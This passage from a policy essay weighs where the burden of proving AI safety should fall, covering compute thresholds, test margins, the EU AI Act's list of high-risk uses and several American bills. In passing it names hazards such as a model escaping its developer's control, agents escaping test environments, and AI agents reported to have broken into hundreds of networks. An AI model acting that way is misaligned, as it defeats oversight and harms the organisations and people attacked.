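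A margin works only if the warning signs appear early enough. Suppose they appear at a certain amount of compute and the danger appears at *g* times as much. If a developer tests its models each time compute grows by a factor of *r*, it can be sure of detecting the signs before the danger appears only if *g* is greater than *r*. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

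Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how large the gap *g* is, or whether it exists. A warning sign and the danger may both result from the same underlying skill and appear together. A model might also gain the dangerous ability without ever showing the warning sign. People can also improve a model after it is tested. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. A technique that evaluators had not already used could take up most or all of a sixfold buffer.

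Wider margins would help, but they would also cover more harmless models. Almost any chatbot can deceive a human if someone asks it to, so a ban on that ability, read literally, would cover nearly all of them. The list of precursors would then do little more than separate chatbots from spam filters.

The margin is easier to defend where the danger is a person misusing a model. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more than the public will get, such as the means to retrain the model and a version without safety training, while customers use the model only through a monitored service. If the evaluators fail to misuse the model, a customer with fewer advantages will probably fail too. This doesn't work once the weights are public, because the customer then has the same advantages and more time.

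Another answer is to treat a model as above the line whenever its developer can't show that it's below. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. Anthropic had done so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological misuse without having established that the model needed them. This approach settles who has to prove C(*x*). It also means that the developer, who is best placed to improve the tests, bears the consequences when they are bad.

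Precautionary classification makes sense when crossing the threshold means better security and some blocked requests. A mistake then costs money and inconveniences a few biologists. It is much harder to accept when crossing the threshold means a ban. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can justify their assumptions at all when the risk is a model acting on its own. For this kind of risk, "cannot rule out" would therefore cover nearly every new frontier model, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

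Leaving the decision to developers also has a weakness, because a company that looks less hard will find fewer capabilities it can't rule out. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and have outside experts review them, which would make it harder to get by with a less thorough search. They would still run the tests when the assumptions are doubtful, since a positive result is informative even then, but they would not let anyone cite a negative result as proof of safety.

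Compute is useful here as the simple first screen that Heim and Koessler had in mind. A regulator can use it to decide which developers must run the tests, without having to trust a test first. The EU AI Act comes close to this arrangement. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

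Regulators could catch some of the models that a compute threshold misses by lowering it for biological data or extending it to distilled models. But a program like the one that proposed VX needs so little compute that any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch an enormous number of harmless programs, quite possibly including spam filters.

For large general-purpose models, it seems workable to use a compute threshold to decide who must test, build a safety margin into the tests, and count an inconclusive result against the developer, as long as the consequence is stricter safeguards and not an indefinite ban. A spam filter would be exempt because its maker can show without testing what it is unable to do.

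Opacity still matters for models near a capability threshold. If engineers could read a model and prove that it can't hack, a cautious regulator would exempt it from the burden of showing that it is safe, but she would not exempt an opaque model with the same test results.

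## Tying the burden to hazard categories

A legislature can also exempt spam filters by requiring evidence of safety only for AI systems that have specified uses or could cause specified harms. People call both approaches "risk-based". The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act mostly list uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, while recent American proposals list harms, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A spam filter falls under neither, because sorting mail is not a listed use and a program that can only choose a folder cannot cause any of the listed harms.

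### Safety as a property of uses

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for looking at how a model is used. Their main example is phishing. A persuasive email that a language model writes for a scammer may be identical to one from a marketing department. The linked web page or attachment makes it an attack, and the model has no access to either. A developer therefore could not stop the model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against such misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the spam filters that scan incoming mail.

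Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar distinction in 2024 when he opposed a Californian AI safety bill. He argued that an electric motor is a technology, and that it becomes an application when somebody builds it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In his view, the law should regulate the blender, because nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

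If this is right, the critics' comparison is slightly lopsided, because "spam filter" refers to a use and "frontier model" refers to a kind of model. A mail provider could use a frontier model as its spam filter. The argument from opacity assigns a burden of proof to each model, but Ng's view suggests that the burden also depends on how the model is used. The same model might then need no evidence of safety to sort mail and a great deal to read X-rays.

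But a motor is a poor analogy for a frontier model. A motor's maker can state its power and speed, which rules out most of what it could do in any machine, while nobody can list what a frontier model can do. A motor also ends up in a bomb only if somebody decides to put it there. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that AI agents built by four leading companies broke into hundreds of business and government networks in 2026, and presumably no customer had chosen that use.

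One can accept the point about defences and still support duties on developers. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends rules for developers as well as public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, whatever the source of the attackers' abilities. It warns that the most important of these defences take years to build.

### How a use gets onto the European list

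The AI Act treats two kinds of system as high-risk. The first is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside inspection under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. The second is a system whose provider intends it for a use named in the Act's third annex. The annex names particular uses, such as marking exams or filtering job applications, in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

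A provider can still argue that its system doesn't belong there because it poses no significant risk. For example, the system may only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. The provider must write down its reasons before it sells the system. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

The European Commission can add a use to the list without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. To judge the risk, it must consider factors such as how many people the system could affect, how much they depend on the result and how easily it can be reversed. The Commission must review the list every year, but only the EU's legislators can add a ninth area.

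The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers readable systems as well as neural networks, so a system need not be opaque to be included. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) quotes the Commission's 2020 white paper, which had named "opaque decision-making" among the potential risks of AI, along with discrimination and intrusion into private life. The Commission's summary of the Act gives spam filters and AI in video games as examples of minimal risk.

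### What a provider has to show before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, let people oversee it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. The provider must then declare that the system complies, which for most uses in the annex requires no outside inspector. The default is formally that a system is unsafe until shown to be safe, since the provider may not sell it without this declaration. But the provider who bears this burden also decides whether it has been met, at least until a national authority investigates.

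It is harder to say how much evidence is enough. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined the same wording in Europe's rules for medical devices, where the Commission insisted that cost should play no part. The bodies that certify devices said they were unsure where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added a test of what was reasonable. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible".

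Opacity makes such a standard more troublesome, because a developer can always run one more test on a system that nobody can read. A rule about reasonableness gives it somewhere to stop. If another round of tests costs *c* and would lower the probability of a harm *L* by Δ*p*, the round is worth running when

*c* < Δ*p* · *L*

If the harm would be €10 million, a round of tests that costs €50,000 has to lower its probability by more than half a percentage point to justify its cost. The developer of an opaque system will have to estimate this reduction, Δ*p*, very roughly, but the standard "as far as possible" doesn't specify any quantity to estimate.

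The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in the annex and a year later for products. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the duties unless their makers significantly change the design.

### The recommenders that Parliament listed

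In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add some recommenders to the list. The entry covered social media platforms that the Digital Services Act counts as very large, when they recommend posts by other users, but not a streaming service that recommends its own films. Parliament then negotiated with the Commission and the member states, and the Act they adopted in 2024 has no such entry. According to one of its recitals, AI built into very large platforms already falls under the risk rules of the Digital Services Act, which may be why the negotiators saw no need for the entry.

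Under the amendment, a platform would have had to document a new ranking model and declare compliance before putting it into service, but it could have certified itself, so the change would have been smaller than the amendment's critics might fear. Although it did not add spam filters, an elected parliament was willing to put a safety burden on recommenders, so the idea can't be as absurd as critics of the argument from opacity suggest.

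The final list includes systems for influencing elections, but only if their provider intends them to be used that way. A platform can say that it intends its feed to entertain people. A list of uses is therefore badly suited to harms that are side effects, which are the harms most people suspect recommenders of causing.

### A bill that sends the government to court

A list of harms doesn't depend on what the developer intends. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft federal bill with such a list. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, and notify the Department of Commerce of major incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have to tell the department within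 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a listed kind.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

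A law can therefore use hazard categories without putting the whole burden on developers. Under this bill, the developer has a burden of production, because it must test its models and report the results, but the government has the burden of persuasion. If the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for an opaque model, the model stays in use.

The outcome depends on what the government has to prove to the judge. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon at 20 per cent. The government's lawyers could not show that the model more likely than not has this ability, but they might show that a 20 per cent chance is a foreseeable risk. A judge who accepted that would be letting ignorance about the model's abilities count against the developer after all. She would be less likely to accept it if she read "near-term" strictly and expected the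 government to identify who was about to build the weapon.

The thresholds also treat very different disasters alike. A disaster that kills 100 people and one that kills ten million both exceed the limit of 50 deaths, but if each has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the first amounts to 0.1 expected deaths and the second to 10,000. If judges set one acceptable probability for every case, they will be too strict about the smaller disaster or too lenient about the larger.

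An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill represents the proposals in the company's *Advanced AI Framework*, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. But the framework also describes stronger options. An agency might bar a developer from deploying more models until it completed its missing evaluations, or obtain emergency measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them. The framework also includes a fourth hazard, automated research that could speed up the other three. It covers these four because their harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. These criteria are close to the narrower premise that an advocate of the argument from opacity could adopt.

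Anthropic would have to obey the law it is drafting, so its choice of court enforcement deserves some suspicion. But the choice is defensible, because an official who can stop a model on her own judgement could use that power against a company that has annoyed the president.

### Where other American proposals put the burden

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company, not the government, would have to sue in federal court to challenge the decision. In September the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

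If the government can block a model before a judge rules, the model will presumably stay out of use during the lawsuit. Under Anthropic's bill, it would stay in use until a judge acted. This difference may matter more than the list of harms when the evidence is poor and the court is slow, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, since a judge can't recall them after that.

California may give its officials a similar power. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has endorsed emergency shutdowns when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), an order would take effect immediately, pending judicial review. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe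 or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The state would still have to justify the order, but the model could stay off while a court reviewed it.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes much closer to presuming that a model is unsafe until it is shown to be safe. It would bar developers from releasing a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write these standards, which would have to address cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and systems that improve themselves or escape from test environments.

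An inconclusive audit would count against the developer, but only on whether the model met the standards. If a standard only lists tests to run, a model can pass without anyone showing that it is safe. If a standard requires proof that the model will never escape human control, perhaps no developer can comply.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) argues that AI companies should provide evidence of safety before release, as other industries do. It says that companies selling anything from cars to sandwiches must first provide satisfactory evidence of safety, and adds that nobody would want nuclear reactors tested in the same category as sandwiches. This exaggerates the burden on sandwich sellers, who have to follow hygiene rules and admit inspectors but don't normally submit evidence about a new filling. Developers of spam filters are in much the same position, and few people find that alarming.

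*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes sorting AI models into hazard levels. Federal agencies and national laboratories would set the levels and the safeguards for each, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and check the safeguards while the company is still building the model. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before deployment. For other models, the paper leaves open whether the company would have to wait for the examiners' approval.

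| Proposal | Harms it names | How a model can be out of use | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons, cyberattack, escape from control | A judge halts it at the government's request | It stays in use |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Catastrophic risks | The government blocks it; the company may sue | Not settled |
| California's proposal | Imminent catastrophe, loss of control | Officials halt it; the company may sue | It stays in use |
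| Cantwell's framework | Cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, self-improvement | It starts there and stays until it passes an audit | It stays out of use |
| Hazard-level paper | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control | High-risk defence AI starts there and waits for tests | Not settled |

None of these is law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

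### Hazard levels from reactors and laboratories

The hazard-level paper takes the nuclear industry as one of its models. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by the radioactive material inside them. For each material *i* it sets a threshold *T*ᵢ, and a facility that holds quantities *q*ᵢ reaches a given category when

Σ *q*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ ≥ 1

If a building holds half the threshold amount of one material and 60 per cent of the threshold amount of another, the fractions add up to 1.1. That is more than 1, so the building is in the category. An inspector can work this out from an inventory before anyone discusses how good the safeguards are.

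Nobody can list all of a frontier model's abilities, so examiners would have to rely on tests, which can miss some. Abilities also don't add up the way doses of radiation do. A model with half the skill needed to build a biological weapon and 60 per cent of the skill needed to carry out a major cyberattack may be unable to do either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought experts together to discuss standard risk tiers for AI. They favoured numerical models that connect dangerous abilities with expected harm, and systematic qualitative models where numerical ones don't work.

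Biosafety levels, the paper's other model, are more helpful for deciding what to do when a danger is unknown. American laboratories handle the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola, at level 4. The government's manual tells them to treat a close relative of one of these viruses the same way until there is enough data to reclassify it. This rule presumes that an agent is unsafe until shown otherwise, but it applies only when the agent resembles something known to be dangerous. It doesn't prove too much, because students can still grow baker's yeast without first proving that it is harmless.

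A regulator could copy this rule for AI. If a developer's last model was at the top level, its successor would start there, and the developer would need evidence to move it down. A spam filter would start at the bottom. The regulator would have to define resemblance carefully, however. X adapted its ranking model from a language model, so a rule about architecture might put a social media feed in the top level. The regulator would do better to compare what the systems can produce and what they are permitted to do.

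### A model with no fixed use

The AI Act's list of uses is hard to apply to general-purpose models because it depends on the purpose the provider intends. A chatbot sold for help with anything may not be intended for any particular listed use. An employer that adapts it to rank job applicants can take on the provider's duties. Defenders of the list think this is right, since the employer chose the use and knows most about it.

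But the employer knows very little about the model. The Act requires the original developer to share the necessary information, unless the developer has clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer may therefore use one sentence in its terms of service to leave the burden with a customer who has neither the weights nor the training data. If the employer tests the model on its own 200 applicants a year and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5 per cent. The developer could learn far more by pooling results from thousands of employers.

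Duties on deployers also don't stop criminals, who won't comply with them. A list of harms avoids this problem because it is based on what the model could help anyone do. It can also cover specialised models that fall below compute thresholds. For example, *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that China's AI safety framework has five tiers of risk and puts applications that design pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" tier.

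### A credit score that anyone can read

Lenders have long used scorecards that fit on a sheet of paper. A lender might give 60 points for never missing a payment, 40 for three years at the same address and 30 for a permanent job, and approve loans at 100 points. A nurse who has never missed a payment, but who moved to town last year for a permanent job, scores 90 and is refused. Her neighbour, who has never missed a payment and has lived next door for ten years but has no permanent job, scores 100 and gets the loan.

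This scorecard isn't opaque, so the argument from opacity gives no reason to put a burden on its maker. The European list still imposes one, because it includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Scoring borrowers is a form of profiling, so the lender can't claim the exception for systems without significant risk. The lender also has to assess the scorecard's effect on fundamental rights.

The list seems right here. Anyone can read off what the card will do to each applicant, but the lender has to collect data to find out how many recent migrants apply and whether people who move house really repay less often. A transparent system's effects depend on the people it is used on, so it can need testing for much the same reason as an opaque one.

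The adjacent exemption, for AI that detects financial fraud, is harder to defend. It lets a bank use an opaque neural network to freeze customers' cards without meeting the high-risk duties, though the bank must meet them for a one-page credit scorecard. Fraud detection protects customers, but a person whose card stops working abroad may be worse off than one who is refused a loan.

The definition of AI may also make opacity relevant again. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission suggested that some well-established methods, including logistic regression, can fall outside the definition because they do only basic data processing. Many scorecards are built with logistic regression, so a bank could argue that its scorecard isn't AI. The Act would then apply only to scores from more complicated methods, which tend to be harder to interpret.

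American lists of harms don't cover credit scoring, because refusing someone a loan doesn't cause harm on the scale of 50 deaths. Each list reflects a judgement about which harms matter, so a lender could reasonably carry a burden under one list but not another.

### A harm that nobody listed

A harm may be missing from a hazard list because nobody foresaw it or because the writers chose to leave it out. Anthropic's three grounds for blocking a model don't include conventional attacks, although CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that government auditors got four popular chatbots to plan such attacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation, which is not among Anthropic's four hazards. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial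 intelligence* discusses how companies come to prioritise different risks.

One remedy is a catch-all category. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies' safety frameworks that lists four categories of risk and adds a step for identifying others. The added step covers any risk that could "reasonably foreseeably" cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. METR (2025) based a November revision mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. METR does not claim that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

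The term "large-scale" keeps spam filters out of the catch-all category. Without it, someone could always imagine a filter hiding an important email. The word "foreseeably" weakens the category more, because the less people understand a model, the fewer of its harms they can foresee. But if the developer also had to rule out unforeseeable harms, it would have to prove that nothing terrible could happen, and no finite set of tests can prove that about a model that can use tools.

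A general duty of care would also cover unlisted harms, since a developer can breach it in ways no legislator has described. Under ordinary negligence law, however, the injured person would again bear the burden of proof.

Defenders of lists can also promise to revise them. Anthropic expects its own set of hazards to change and wants an agency to review annually which developers the rules cover. Cantwell wants regular updates to the standards, and the hazard-level paper proposes testing its levels against real incidents. Cantwell's list already includes agents that escape from test environments, a hazard that legislators probably would not have thought of a few years earlier.

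Revision can be slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for the uses in its annex will begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Adding a use to an existing area should be quicker, but a harm outside the eight areas would need another round of legislation. A late revision will still help later applicants if the harm is a kind of unfair refusal that nobody had noticed, but it can't help people who have already died in a catastrophe.
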